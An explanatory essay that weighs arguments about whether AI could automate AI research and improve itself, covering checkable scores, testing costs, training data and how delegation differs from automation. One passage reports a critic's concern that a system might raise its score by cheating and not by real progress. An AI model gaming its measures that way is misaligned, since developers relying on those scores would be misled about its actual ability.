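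Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example of a model that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He argues that AI could still become good at AI research because the field, like mathematics, has many results that a program can check. A system that gets a reliable score for each attempt can make up for poor judgement with persistence, speed and practice. Once it was good at AI research, it could help build systems that were good at other things. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

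One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that improving a score is the easy part. Somebody first has to turn a vague aim such as general intelligence into a score that a system can't raise by cheating, and she thinks this is most of the work of building such an AI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can measure how well a language model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly a system masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. (The last test may be impossible even for an ideal reasoner, since nobody had yet measured Mercury's orbit precisely enough.) He adds that methods that raise one score are often useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation,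 and it later proved good at generating images.

This reply is strong when tests are cheap. Suppose one idea in a hundred works, and testing each takes an hour on a single graphics processor. A system that picks ideas at random needs about 100 hours of processor time to find a good one. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs about 10 hours, but the 90 hours saved would have cost very little. If each test instead takes a month on a company's largest cluster, the better researcher saves 90 months of cluster time. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that show up in small experiments, and judgement remains valuable for those that appear only in very large models.

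The kind of work that makes up most of AI research also matters. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) assumes that much of it reduces to software engineering, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like theirs. If a laboratory can make most of its progress by raising well-defined scores, the poor judgement they found may hardly slow it down.

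Training data could be another obstacle. Wu argues that defining good measures depends heavily on data and practice environments, and that Patel simply assumes AI will produce them. If a system has to learn each new skill from thousands of examples, and only human experts can supply or grade them, then more AI researchers won't speed up the supply of examples.

To test this, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in this first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. Neither task required expertise outside machine learning, so Patel expects AI systems that do research to be able to do both.

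However, the study used public collections of text, and the missing skills may need other kinds of data. A good example of when to give up on a research project would need to include the project's history, the decision and its outcome. Few people write all of that down, and it can take months to learn whether the decision was right. AI systems could create such examples by running many short projects, but those might not teach them how to manage long ones. In that case, scarce data would slow improvement in judgement most, while programming and mathematics kept advancing.

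### Delegating tasks and automating research

In September 2026, Narayanan raised a different objection, that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating the whole process. People keep the parts that are hard to specify. A researcher may hand an agent every experiment in a project and still decide what the project is for, which surprising results deserve attention and when to stop. Counting the delegated tasks would make the research look almost fully automated, even though it still depends on her decisions.

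This description fits well with what Anthropic's staff told METR and with the failures of the agents that had to run a whole project alone. But the division of work isn't fixed. People now delegate programming tasks they would have done themselves two years ago, and agents may learn to handle more of the hard-to-specify parts if they get enough practice.

Delegation can also speed up research a lot before that happens. If people kept only the work that took a quarter of the original research time, and AI did the rest instantly, research could go up to four times as fast, which is twice the speed-up that METR estimates for Anthropic today. To go beyond a fourfold speed-up, people would have to make their decisions faster or trust AI systems to make more of them.
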